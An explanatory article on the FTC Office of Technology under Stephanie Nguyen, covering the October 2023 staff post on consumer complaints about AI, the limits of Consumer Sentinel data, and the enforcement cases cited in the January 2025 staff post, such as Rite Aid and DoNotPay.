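# The FTC's Office of Technology under Stephanie T. Nguyen on consumer complaints about AI

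## The Office of Technology and the complaint database

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. On 3 October 2023, two FTC employees published *Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI* on the agency's technology blog. The short article sorted a year of consumer complaints about artificial intelligence by type of harm. On 3 January 2025, FTC staff published *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm*, which drew on the agency's lawsuits and settlements rather than complaints. It explained to companies what those cases required of anyone selling or using an AI product.

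Simon Fondrie-Teitler and Amritha Jayanti wrote the October 2023 post. The Washington Times (2023) placed them in the agency's Bureau of Competition and its Office of Technology, an in-house group of technologists. The January 2025 post is credited only to staff of the Office of Technology and of the Division of Advertising Practices, which polices advertising claims. Stephanie T. Nguyen founded the Office of Technology and led it when both posts appeared. She did not sign the October 2023 post, and in January 2025 staff thanked her as one of seven contributors. The wording of both posts is therefore the staff's, and readers looking for Nguyen's own view of the work need her speeches and interviews.

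### Technologists in a law enforcement agency

Nguyen is a designer and researcher. Before joining the FTC, according to its biography of her, she worked at the US Digital Service, a White House unit that builds online public services, and did research at the MIT Media Lab and Consumer Reports on topics including fees in food delivery apps and privacy in mental health apps. She became the FTC's acting Chief Technologist in October 2021 and its permanent Chief Technologist on 3 October 2022, under Chair Lina M. Khan. She left in 2025 and is now a senior fellow at Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy. According to the center's profile, *Stephanie Nguyen*, she also led FTC studies of investment in generative AI and of surveillance pricing.

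The office dates from 17 February 2023, and the commissioners approved it by four votes to none. The launch announcement (FTC, 2023) listed three tasks, starting with support for investigations and cases. The others were to advise staff and commissioners on policy and research, and to follow new technology in contact with outside experts. The office's founding post, *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, which The Washington Times (2023) quoted as Nguyen's own words, describes a precedent from the 1930s, when radio was new and full of advertisements for quack cures. When complaints about an advertisement came in, FTC staff asked the seller for every version of the advertising copy and for a sample and formula of the product, then consulted government doctors and scientists. The new office was to do something similar for software, using experts employed by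 the FTC.

The Office of Technology stayed small. In *The Great Doing*, a June 2024 keynote to a research conference in Rio de Janeiro, Nguyen (2024) put the team at about a dozen people. The team included a software engineer who had built a privacy browser for the iPhone, a data journalist who had covered algorithmic discrimination, a mathematician who had studied online advertising, and a technologist who had simplified income checks for food stamps.

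In an interview with Marketplace, *How the FTC's new technology office will regulate Big Tech* (2023), Nguyen described how the office's technologists work with the agency's lawyers. The office triages casework with the Bureau of Consumer Protection and the Bureau of Competition. Its technologists then help draft the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that compels a company to hand over information. If a firm sets prices by algorithm, for example, the FTC would ask how the firm developed the pricing model and what inputs, variables and parameters it uses. The technologists review the answers with the attorneys and help design the remedy, meaning the changes a company must make after a settlement or judgment. In the Rio speech, Nguyen said the FTC had required firms to delete algorithms trained on illegally collected data in nearly a dozen actions.

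Nguyen said in that speech that the office's purpose was to protect the public, workers and businesses from unfair and deceptive conduct, not to publish papers. She said these were her own views and not the Commission's, and parts of the speech go further than an agency statement usually would. She argued that "notice and choice", the practice of putting the terms in a privacy policy and treating the user's click as consent, has failed because it leaves users to manage complexity they cannot see through. Her team therefore started from how a company makes its money, and also examined the chips and cloud services a product depends on and the intermediaries that collect data along the way.

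### Deception, unfairness and the standing of a blog post

The law behind both posts is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Section 5 is not specific to AI. In the January 2025 post, FTC staff wrote that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

The FTC set out the three elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement. First, a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances, so an outlandish misreading does not count. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. For example, a dealer might repair a crashed car and advertise it as accident-free. The claim is false, an ordinary buyer would believe it, and buyers pay less for crashed cars. The FTC does not have to prove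 that the dealer meant to deceive.

A practice can be unfair without involving a false claim. Under the test Congress added to the Act in 1994, it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. For example, a phone company might add five dollars a month to customers' bills for a service they never ordered. Each charge is small, but over a million bills the injury is substantial. Customers cannot avoid a charge they have no reason to expect, and it benefits neither them nor competition. In AI cases, deception is the natural charge against a firm that overstates what its software can do, while unfairness can apply to a shop whose cameras wrongly flag customers as thieves, even if the shop never promised them anything.

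A staff blog post has no legal force of its own. The Commission acts by vote of its commissioners and makes rules only after a formal procedure with public comment. Staff posts go through neither process. A company that breaks certain rules can owe civil penalties, but a company cannot violate a blog post. If the FTC sued a company for ignoring a post's advice, the agency's lawyers would still have to prove a breach of Section 5 or of some other law or rule. A post also does not bind later commissioners. Company lawyers can still use it to learn what the people who open investigations are looking at.

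### How Consumer Sentinel works

The complaints behind the October 2023 post came from the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database that the FTC has run since 1997. A complaint here means a consumer's report. (Lawyers also use the word for the document in which the FTC accuses a company, which is a different thing, a legal complaint.)

People can file a report with the FTC, online or by phone, in as much or as little detail as they like, or with another organization that passes it on to the database. According to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025), the agency's own channels brought in 41% of reports in 2024. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, sent 26%, and the Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that take complaints about companies, sent 17%. The rest came from state attorneys general, the Internet Crime Complaint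 Center, foreign agencies and companies such as Microsoft. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) records 70 new data sources in 2025.

The FTC then sorts the reports into 29 top categories, such as imposter scams, debt collection and health care. None of them is for AI, so complaints about chatbots or cloned voices go under other categories, and anyone studying them has to search for them.

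Only law enforcement agencies can search the individual reports, though private organizations also contribute them. The public gets aggregate figures. According to an undated law-firm note on JD Supra, an investigator can look up any company, ask for an alert when new complaints about it arrive, and find other agencies interested in the same target. The note also describes two FTC lists, "Top Violator" and "Surge", of companies with a suspicious pattern of complaints. It reports that 93.8% of FTC enforcement actions are against companies found in the database. This doesn't establish the note's conclusion that the targets come from the database, because with tens of millions of reports on file, most companies of any size will appear there whether or not a complaint started the case.

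The FTC does not intervene in individual disputes, so it does not directly recover money for a person who files a complaint. This is partly because its job is to enforce the law in the public interest, not to act as anyone's lawyer, and partly because it receives far more reports than it can pursue individually. According to the FTC's account of its 2026 testimony to Congress, it received 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and brought 40 actions over fraudulent schemes in fiscal year 2025. People who do get money back generally get it through such cases, which produced more than $1.8 billion in redress that fiscal year.

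Twice a year, the FTC deletes reports older than five years from the database, unless an agency has asked it to keep them for litigation. Around the end of 2027, it will therefore start deleting the complaints that staff read for the October 2023 post. People outside law enforcement have never been able to search these complaints, so they could not repeat the staff's sorting.

### What the totals measure

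The FTC counted 6,471,708 reports for 2024, up from 5,548,815 the year before. About 2.6 million concerned fraud, 1.1 million concerned identity theft, and 2.8 million concerned other matters. Of those who reported fraud, 38% said they had lost money. Their reported losses totaled $12.5 billion, with a median of $497. According to the testimony, reported fraud losses for 2025 were $15.9 billion.

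The yearly number of complaints depends on who sends in reports as well as on what companies do, so the jump in 2024 does not show a jump in wrongdoing. Complaints about credit bureaus, the companies that keep credit histories, rose from 713,044 to 1,353,175, which accounts for more than two thirds of the whole increase. In November 2024, the database stopped taking credit bureau reports from the CFPB and the Better Business Bureaus, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). That change alone will make later totals lower.

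The FTC also does not verify the reports. Most people who file them presumably believe what they write, but some knowingly file false ones. The FTC's Winter 2026 newsletter mentions two Texas fraud prosecutions that involved false identity theft reports filed with the agency. Investigators therefore have to treat a complaint as a lead and establish the facts separately.

### Who complains and who does not

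The larger problem is that many victims never file a complaint. Keith Anderson, a former FTC economist, analyzed the agency's fraud surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (2021). He found that victims complained to someone other than family and friends in only about 45% of instances. Even that figure overstates how many complaints reach the authorities, because it includes complaints to the seller. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports an FTC estimate that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about sixteen times the losses they reported. That is the top of the agency's range, so the true multiple could be much smaller.

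Even if many victims stay silent, complaints can be a fair sample if all groups of victims are equally likely to complain. Devesh Raval, an FTC economist writing in a personal capacity, tested whether they are in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018). Complaint counts alone can't show this, because a neighbourhood with few complaints may have few victims or many who don't complain. Raval therefore used nine finished enforcement cases in which the companies' own customer records identified the victims. He matched those victims, and the people who had complained about the same companies, to the census profile of their zip codes.

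The number of complaints per 1,000 victims ranged from 0.35 to 144. The lowest rate was in a case with over 12 million victims who each lost between $40 and $90, and the highest was in a sham business opportunity that cost 1,801 people about $2,800 each. Small losses spread over many people hardly show up in the complaints. In the October 2018 draft, complaints relative to victims also fell by 61% as the black share of a zip code's population rose from zero to 100%, and by 43% as the Hispanic share did. The effect was statistically significant in six of the nine cases for black residents and in five for Hispanic residents.

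Raval also looked for the cause of the gap. Not knowing where to complain was a poor explanation, because the gap did not shrink when thousands of dollars were at stake and victims had every reason to find out. Distrust of government also fit poorly, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus had the same pattern. He settled on lower social trust in general in these areas, which seems plausible, though he reached it more by elimination than by direct measurement.

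Raw complaint counts can hide this. Using 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018, Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, found that heavily black areas complain more per head than other areas. The two results are compatible if those areas also have far more victims. In the 2015 data, their complaint rate was only slightly above that of areas with few black residents, but when Raval reweighted the complaints to account for victims who did not complain, their estimated victimization rate was more than three times as high. The correction assumes that nine fraud cases are representative of fraud in general, and it describes neighbourhoods rather than individuals, so the direction of the difference deserves more weight than its exact size.

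None of the nine cases was about AI, and complaints about AI probably have a further gap. In Raval's account of the steps from fraud to complaint, the victim must first realize that something has happened. A person who loses money to a voice-clone call usually finds out, but a rental applicant whom an algorithm scored badly may never learn that an algorithm was involved. FTC staff wrote in January 2025 that consumers encounter AI "whether they know it or not". Consumers are least likely to report the harms that Nguyen's team looked for, which occur in systems they don't see. Investigators can learn from Sentinel that a kind of harm exists, often early and in useful detail, but they cannot determine from the complaints how common it is compared with other kinds.

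## October 2023: what consumers complained about

For the October 2023 post, Fondrie-Teitler and Jayanti went through a year of Consumer Sentinel reports for complaints about AI and sorted them by theme. They found thousands, The Washington Times reported. The reports dated back to around October 2022, so they covered ChatGPT's launch that November and most of its first year in public use. The FTC has since removed the post from its website, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*, but newspapers and law firms summarized it at the time.

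None of those summaries gives the exact number of complaints, the share under each theme, the search terms, or the rules for assigning complaints to themes. Readers therefore can't tell whether ten people or a thousand complained about facial recognition, or what the search missed. A search for "artificial intelligence", for example, would miss a customer who wrote that "the robot hung up on me" and include someone who blamed AI for an ordinary computer fault. "Thousands" is also a small number for this database, since even 10,000 complaints about AI would have been less than 0.2% of the reports for 2023.

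The authors acknowledged that they had not investigated whether the complaints matched real AI applications and practices, according to a summary by the lawyer Yaron Dori and two colleagues. Sentinel reports are usually unverified, but even an accurate account of a loss may name the wrong cause. A man may correctly report that a company closed his account but wrongly blame an algorithm when a clerk closed it. The complaints are therefore better evidence of what happened to people than of AI's role in it.

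The Office of Technology grouped the themes in consumers' complaints by stage of the technology's life: how companies build AI, how it works with users, and what people do with it.

### How companies build AI

The copyright complaints concerned scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. According to a summary of the post on JD Supra, people objected to developers copying their work from the web and feared losing their living to models trained on it. Developers harm writers, artists and musicians first by copying their work without permission and then by selling a substitute. These harms are legally different, because copying may be unlawful even if the artist never loses a commission, while losing commissions to a cheaper rival is usually just competition. An illustrator may also never have used the developer's product, which would make her complaint an odd fit for a consumer protection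 agency.

Complaints about biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that identify a person, mostly concerned voice recordings. People worried that companies would use their customers' recordings without consent to train models or to make "voice prints", which software can use to recognize a speaker. Customers cannot replace their voices as they would a stolen password. Earlier in 2023, the FTC had already accused Amazon and its home-camera company, Ring, of violating customers' privacy by training algorithms on their highly private data.

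### How AI works with users

The complaints about bias often concerned facial recognition. Some customers could not prove their identity to a company because the data used to train its software underrepresented people like them. Such software typically compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document, and a customer whose photos do not match may be unable to open an account or get into an existing one. The company that requires the check locks these customers out, but the supplier that trained the software may be at fault. Dori and colleagues also mention "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots produce, among the complaints about inaccuracy.

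Other people complained about customer service. Some could not get past an automated agent to reach a person. Others believed that an AI had suspended or banned their accounts by mistake, and they had no person to appeal to.

Suppose a woman sells secondhand clothes on an online marketplace, and an automated system flags her account as fraudulent and closes it with $900 of her earnings inside. She appeals through a form, gets an automated refusal within a minute, and finds no way to reach a person. She then reports to the FTC that an AI banned her by mistake. To establish that the ban was an unfair practice under Section 5, an investigator would have to show that it meets all three parts of the unfairness test.

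Substantial injury is the easiest part to show. The seller has lost money, and if the marketplace treats many sellers this way, the total loss is large. Someone who lost only a photo-sharing account would have a weaker case, because the FTC does not ordinarily treat distress alone as substantial injury. The investigator would still need to find out whether the marketplace kept the $900 or paid it later, and how many other sellers it treated the same way.

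The seller must also have been unable to reasonably avoid the injury. She could hardly avoid a ban she had no reason to expect. But if the marketplace had warned her twice about counterfeit handbags, or if the closure notice included a phone number she overlooked, the marketplace's lawyers would argue that she could have avoided the injury. The investigator would need the account history, the notices and the terms of service.

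The last part weighs the injury against the benefits, and the marketplace would say that automated bans protect buyers from fraud. That is true, but her complaint is about the missing appeal, so the fairer comparison is between what human review would cost and what it would prevent. Say the marketplace bans 100,000 accounts a year, 10,000 of the banned users appeal, and each review costs $5. Human review then costs $50,000 a year. If 2% of the bans are mistakes and each mistake costs a seller $300, sellers lose $600,000, and saving $50,000 does not justify that. If only 0.1% are mistakes, sellers lose $30,000, and the marketplace has a decent defense. (This assumes that every wrongly banned seller appeals and that reviewers catch every mistake.)

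The case could therefore depend on an error rate that no complainant can know and that the FTC would have to get from the company with a civil investigative demand. The investigator would also have to confirm that software made the decision, although this matters less than the complaint suggests, since a careless clerk would do the seller the same damage if there were no appeal. If the marketplace had falsely promised that a person reads every appeal, the FTC could allege deception and would not need to weigh the harm against the benefits. An investigator would probably check the company's promises first.

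### What people do with AI

In the complaints about scams, the culprit is instead a criminal using a tool that somebody else built, and anyone with a phone or an email address can be a victim. Phishing emails, which imitate a bank or an employer to obtain passwords, used to be recognizable by their bad spelling, but scammers can now have a chatbot write them without the mistakes. In a voice-cloning scam, the criminal generates speech in a relative's voice and calls the family to extort money. The authors also named romance scams, in which a criminal fakes a relationship before asking for money, and other financial fraud.

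The JD Supra summary's claim that generative AI "could" turbocharge romance scams and financial fraud is a forecast, not a count of victims. Complaints are also poor evidence of AI's role in phishing, because the recipient of a well-written email cannot tell whether a chatbot or a person wrote it.

Scammers are harder to find than the companies whose tools they use. In earlier guidance, which the law firm Mintz quoted in *FTC Chair Lina Khan* (2023), the FTC warned that Section 5 can apply to anyone who makes or sells a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its only purpose. A voice-cloning service that lets anyone copy any voice might fit that description, but a general-purpose chatbot that can write good phishing emails probably would not.

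### Close watch, existing law and Senator Cruz

According to the paper, the FTC was closely watching the AI market and companies' conduct as new products appeared, and aimed to prevent harm by "applying the law". The summaries mention neither a proposed new rule nor an accusation against a named company.

Whether existing law reached that far was already in dispute. In a letter dated 11 September 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023), Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, accused FTC Chair Lina Khan of planning to police AI without authorization from Congress. He was reacting in particular to a leaked civil investigative demand in which the FTC asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about its training data. Cruz accepted that the FTC could sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, but argued that it could not regulate an AI system's code or data in advance to prevent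 bias. His reasons were that the FTC had traditionally looked at the harm from a product's use, not at its design, and that policing training data would mean policing protected speech. He compared such regulation to regulating the design of cell phones to enforce the do-not-call registry.

Cruz also objected that the agency lacked evidence. He wrote that "more than fearmongering and fanciful speculation are required by law" to open an investigation. The FTC could issue a demand only if it had "reason to believe" that a company held evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice.

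In late September, Khan said that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices covered AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Chair Warns Artificial Intelligence Industry of Vigorous Enforcement* (2023). On 4 October, the day after the post appeared, she said that "there's no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and that the laws against unfair competition, collusion, discrimination and deception still applied.

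This answers only part of the letter, since Cruz had not claimed that AI was exempt. He and Khan disagreed about whether the FTC could examine how a company trains its models before anyone had shown that the product caused harm. The complaints support Khan to some extent, because people who report losing accounts or money are not speculating. They do little to justify the demand to OpenAI, because unverified complaints about AI in general are not evidence about one company. But Cruz also asked for more than the standard he cited required. Under that standard, the company only had to hold relevant evidence, yet he asked the FTC for proof that there was reason to believe OpenAI had broken the law.

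On 21 November 2023, the FTC passed a resolution that let a single commissioner, instead of a majority, approve civil investigative demands in AI investigations, according to Foley's *FTC Weighs in on Threats to Competition from Artificial Intelligence*.

### Copyright after the post

The agency pursued the copyright theme furthest, although its authority was least certain there. Khan made her remark about exemptions at an online roundtable on generative AI and the creative economy. In her prepared *Remarks of Chair Khan* (2023), she said the FTC wanted to hear directly from creators, who might see their life's work "appropriated into models over which they have no control". Twelve people spoke, including a screenwriter, a novelist, a concept artist and representatives of voice actors and fashion models.

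Their accounts were more detailed than the summaries of the complaints. The FTC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023), published that December, describes a New York voice actor whose employer of several years let them go because it had enough recordings to synthesize their voice. A member of the Authors Guild who wrote marketing copy reportedly lost three quarters of their work when clients switched to AI. The editor of a science fiction magazine had to close submissions temporarily after receiving hundreds of apparently machine-written stories. Several speakers also objected to having to opt out of training one company at a time, especially when the companies did not disclose whose work they had used.

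Named speakers at the roundtable described the circumstances behind the complaints, but they were no more representative than the complaints were. Three copyright scholars, Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag (2023), pointed out that 11 of the 12 speakers were or represented individual creators, and the twelfth spoke for programmers who objected to AI training on their code. Nobody who had developed AI systems took part. Mintz noted that the commissioners did not explain what the FTC would do for creators, and that Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter spoke of possible "gaps in the law that need to be filled".

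On 30 October, the FTC sent a comment to the US Copyright Office, which was collecting views on AI. The FTC argued that training an AI tool on protected work without the creator's consent may violate copyright law. It said this training may also be an unfair method of competition or an unfair or deceptive practice, especially if it deceives consumers or "diminishes the value" of the creator's existing or future works. It added that conduct that complies with copyright law might still violate Section 5.

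Law firms treated this as a warning to their clients. WilmerHale (2023) read the October post together with an August 2023 post in which the FTC told sellers of generative AI that they "may need" to disclose how far their training data included copyrighted material. On that reading, the risk came from hiding the source of the material, because buyers who knew it might choose a different tool. Hogan Lovells' *The FTC's AI Enforcement* highlighted the broader claim that a company could break Section 5 with AI-generated content that infringed no copyright.

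That broader claim drew the strongest criticism. Samuelson and colleagues objected that courts, not the FTC, decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, the exception that permits some copying without consent. They also argued that a fall in the value of a creator's work cannot be the test of unfairness, because all competition reduces what existing producers earn. They thought requiring consent would favor large companies, which can better afford to obtain it. *The FTC is Meddling in AI Creativity* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, went further and denied that the agency had any jurisdiction over copyright. Stout (2026) argued in the George Mason Law Review that the FTC should not treat copying that copyright law excuses as unfair competition.

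The scholars also cited two early lawsuits, against Stability AI and Meta, in which judges had dismissed creators' unfair competition claims. One ground was that federal copyright law displaces such claims under state law, which makes the rulings less relevant to the FTC because Section 5 is itself federal law. The other ground is a bigger problem for the FTC, because both judges found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly shown how anyone was deceived or treated unfairly.

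The critics' objections are much weaker when a buyer is misled. If someone sells an AI-generated song as the work of a known musician, the FTC can bring an ordinary deception case without deciding any copyright question. Samuelson and colleagues accepted that the agency has authority over this kind of misrepresentation. The FTC has no such case when a model imitates an artist's style and the result is honestly labeled.

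In the December report, staff repeated the argument about training without consent but dropped the opening reference to conduct that "may violate the copyright laws", so the claim no longer depended on infringement. In support, they cited a 1937 ruling that a copyright "is not a license to engage in unfair competition", which concerns what a copyright owner may do and has little bearing on people who copy. Nguyen was one of the report's three lead staffers, according to the FTC, and the commissioners voted 3–0 to issue it. In the conclusion, staff conceded that many of the creators' concerns lay beyond the Commission's jurisdiction.

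## January 2025: what the staff told companies to do

In the January 2025 post, FTC staff listed four factors for companies to consider, drawn from the agency's recent work. They ended by urging companies to protect the public before their tools became "a future FTC case study".

FTC staff began by declining to define "safety", since people use the word for different things. Some discussions of AI safety are about whether an AI system could one day wipe out humanity, and staff wrote that such speculation was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns". They focused instead on harms already occurring: commercial surveillance, fraud and impersonation, and illegal discrimination. Staff were describing the agency's job, not assessing how likely extinction is.

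Most of the companies in the post settled or were still in court. A company that settles accepts conditions without a judge deciding whether the accusations are true, so the conduct described below is what the FTC alleged.

### Preventing harm: Rite Aid

Staff advised companies to take the steps needed to prevent harm both before and after they release a product. Their example was Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC sued in December 2023. (Staff wrote "last year", probably because they drafted the text in 2024.)

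The FTC's legal complaint (2023) describes how the system worked. Rite Aid kept a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often with blurry photos from security cameras or employees' phones. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Cameras captured customers' faces, and software from an outside supplier compared them with the watchlist and gave each match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid chose with the supplier, employees got an alert on their phones. The alert generally showed both pictures and an instruction, but not the score. For most people on the watchlist, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

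The system allegedly produced thousands of false matches. In five days, it generated more than 900 alerts for a single photo, in over 130 stores across the country. A store in the Bronx added another photo in May 2020, and by July the system had produced over 1,000 alerts for it, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a photo they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

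The FTC accused Rite Aid of never testing the software's accuracy before using it. The company did not ask its first supplier for test results, even though the supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid then ran a pilot without measuring the rate of false alerts, and later switched to a second supplier without seeking test results from it either. The company also did not track errors once the system was running. The first system had no way to record what happened after an alert. Company policy required employees to record every outcome in the second system, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two thirds of alerts.

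Even a good accuracy figure from the supplier would not have been enough to work out what share of alerts were false. For example, software might catch everyone on the watchlist and wrongly flag only one in 1,000 other customers. If one customer in 5,000 is on the watchlist, then among 100,000 customers the software would flag 20 people correctly and about 100 wrongly, so about five out of six alerts would be false. That share depends on how many people on the watchlist come in and how good the photos are, so Rite Aid could learn it only by checking alerts in its own stores.

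The missing records also affected the FTC's evidence on discrimination. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, so customers in those areas were more likely to be scanned. The FTC relied on confidence scores to argue that the software also made more mistakes there. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since nobody had counted the errors by race.

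The FTC's legal theory was unfairness. Employees had allegedly not only embarrassed customers but also searched them and turned them away without their medicine. Customers could hardly avoid the system, because Rite Aid did not disclose it and told employees not to reveal it. The FTC also asserted that no benefits outweighed the harm, though its account of the injuries doesn't estimate how much theft the system prevented. It separately charged Rite Aid with violating a 2010 data security order by, among other things, vetting many suppliers orally and keeping no supporting documents.

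Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023). The company described the system as a pilot program in a limited number of stores that it had ended more than three years earlier. No judge ruled on the allegations. On 26 February 2024, a federal judge in Pennsylvania entered the order the two sides had agreed on, according to the FTC.

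Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It must delete the images it collected and any algorithms developed from them. Before using another automated biometric surveillance system, it must have proof that the system is accurate, and it must shut the system down if it cannot control the risks. It must also notify people when it adds them to a database or acts against them, and answer their complaints in writing.

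Robinson, Graeden and colleagues argued in *Consumer protection in the age of AI* that losing a model hurts a company more than a fine does, because such models typically cost millions to develop. That argument fits companies that train their own models better than it fits Rite Aid, which got its software from suppliers and, by its own account, had stopped using it years before.

Staff drew a broader lesson from the case than it supports. They wrote that companies "offering AI models" must assess and reduce downstream harm, but the FTC sued the store that used the software, not its suppliers. The case is good evidence of what the FTC expects from companies that use facial recognition, but weaker evidence of what it expects from developers.

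### Impersonation, fraud and intimate images

Staff also told companies to detect, deter and stop AI-related impersonation and fraud, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images shared without consent. The staff had few cases to cite here and relied mainly on a new rule and a prize contest.

The rule, in force since 1 April 2024, bans the impersonation of businesses and government agencies and lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. Complaints helped justify the rule. In 2023, the FTC received more than 330,000 reports of business impersonation and nearly 160,000 of government impersonation, together almost half of all fraud reported directly to the agency (FTC, 2024). Reported losses exceeded $1.1 billion, more than three times the 2020 figure.

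However, the rule does not cover the scams people had complained about in which a caller clones a relative's voice, although Section 5 still forbids them. It does apply to a caller who clones a bank employee's voice to pose as the bank. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing "surging complaints", and it also considered a ban on supplying scammers with the tools. The extension was still a proposal when the FTC listed its AI work in January 2025.

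In an account of the rule's first year, the FTC reported several lawsuits, including actions against a scheme posing as an affiliate of the Department of Education and against "phantom" debt collectors, who demand money people do not owe. The account did not mention AI. These cases do not show that the rule has helped against AI-assisted scams, though it may well do so.

The FTC announced the four winners of the contest, the Voice Cloning Challenge, in April 2024. Jayanti, who had co-written the October 2023 post, was one of the contest's four lead staffers. Three small teams shared $35,000, according to the FTC. One proposed software that detects subtle differences between real and synthetic speech. Another proposed adding inaudible distortions to a recording to make the voice harder to clone. The third proposed using sensors to measure signals from a speaker's throat and mouth during recording,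 then marking the audio as human. A larger company, Pindrop Security, won recognition but no money for a detector that checks phone calls in two-second pieces.

In the FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024), the Office of Technology sorted ways to address voice cloning by whether they work before a cloned voice reaches someone, during the call, or afterwards. It preferred to act early because that puts less burden on consumers, but it found no complete solution at any stage. For example, fraudsters can remove a watermark, and a bank that mistakes a cloned voice for a real one may let a thief into an account. The office also warned that AI companies might be liable for assisting illegal activity "in certain circumstances" if they released tools that could be misused and had no guardrails.

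Companies could learn from the contest which defenses existed, but not which ones the law required. The only lawsuit that staff cited under this factor was against MyEx.com, which published people's intimate pictures without consent and charged them to take the pictures down. In 2018, a court ordered the site permanently shut down and its operators to pay the victims. The ruling establishes that the conduct is illegal, but it came well before today's image generators, so it offers little guidance on the duties of a company whose AI tool someone else uses to make such pictures.

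### Deceptive claims about AI

Staff had far more cases about false advertising. In September 2024, the FTC had announced five of them together as Operation AI Comply. Three concerned sellers who promised consumers an income from online stores supposedly run with AI. According to the FTC, Ascend Ecom took at least $25 million from its customers and FBA Machine more than $15.9 million, while Ecommerce Empire Builders charged as much as $35,000 for a store. Federal courts halted all three businesses and put them under receivers while the cases continued. AI was mostly a selling point in these schemes. The FTC's main charge was that the promised profits rarely appeared, and it could have brought much the same case against sellers who made those promises without mentioning AI.

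AI mattered more in the case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and that it employed no attorneys. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It also may not claim without evidence that its product can replace a professional. A company must be able to support such a claim when it makes it, so the FTC did not have to prove that every document the chatbot wrote was bad. The fifth case, against the writing service Rytr over fake reviews, divided the commissioners.

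Two months later, the FTC sued Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools and other venues. According to Inside Global Tech, the agency alleged that Evolv had misrepresented how accurately and cheaply its scanners could find weapons and ignore harmless items, compared with metal detectors. If school staff make a scanner more sensitive to catch more knives, it will also stop more students carrying laptops or water bottles. At one school, this led to a 50% false alarm rate, the news site PYMNTS reported. Evolv agreed to a ban on unsupported claims about weapons detection and to let certain schools cancel their contracts, which usually ran for several years.

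The post also included two newer cases. The FTC accused IntelliVision of making deceptive claims about its facial recognition software, and accessiBe of misrepresenting an AI tool meant to make websites accessible to disabled people. It ordered accessiBe to pay $1 million. The oldest example was from 2015, when the FTC acted against two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective, over claims that they could detect symptoms of melanoma. The agency policed exaggerated claims about software long before generative AI, and this factor has the most settled law behind it.

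### Privacy by default: Alexa

Staff advised companies to make privacy and security the default, and their main example was Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept users' voice recordings, including children's, indefinitely by default and misled users about their ability to delete them. It also alleged that Amazon used unlawfully kept recordings to improve the Alexa algorithm.

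Defaults matter because many people never change them. A parent who sets up a kitchen speaker may not think about where a child's questions go, and a delete button offers little protection if the company keeps the data anyway. The deception charge depends on what Amazon told users about deletion, so it does not establish that training on voice recordings is always illegal.

*Technology is at an Inflection Point*, the FTC's summary of its work up to January 2025, lists Alexa among the cases in which the agency required companies to delete improperly kept data and the models or algorithms trained on it. If the order had covered only the Alexa recordings, the company could have deleted them and still kept what it had gained from them. Staff also warned against quietly changing the terms of service, which a company might do to claim permission to train on data it has already collected.

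### The cases and the complaints

The four factors match the complaints of October 2023 only in part:

| Theme | October 2023 complaints | January 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and errors | Failed identity checks | Rite Aid |
| Voice data | Training and voice prints | Alexa |
| Fraud | Phishing and cloned voices | Impersonation rule, Voice Cloning Challenge |
| Copyright | Scraping of creators' work | No factor of its own |
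| Human appeal | Bans with nobody to appeal to | No factor of its own |
| False claims about AI products | No heading in published summaries | AI Comply, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe |

Even where the themes match, the harms can differ. When customers failed an identity check, the software had typically failed to match them to their own identities, whereas Rite Aid's software mistook customers for other people. Changing the threshold for a match to reduce one kind of error can increase the other, so fixing the problem at Rite Aid would not necessarily help people locked out of their accounts.

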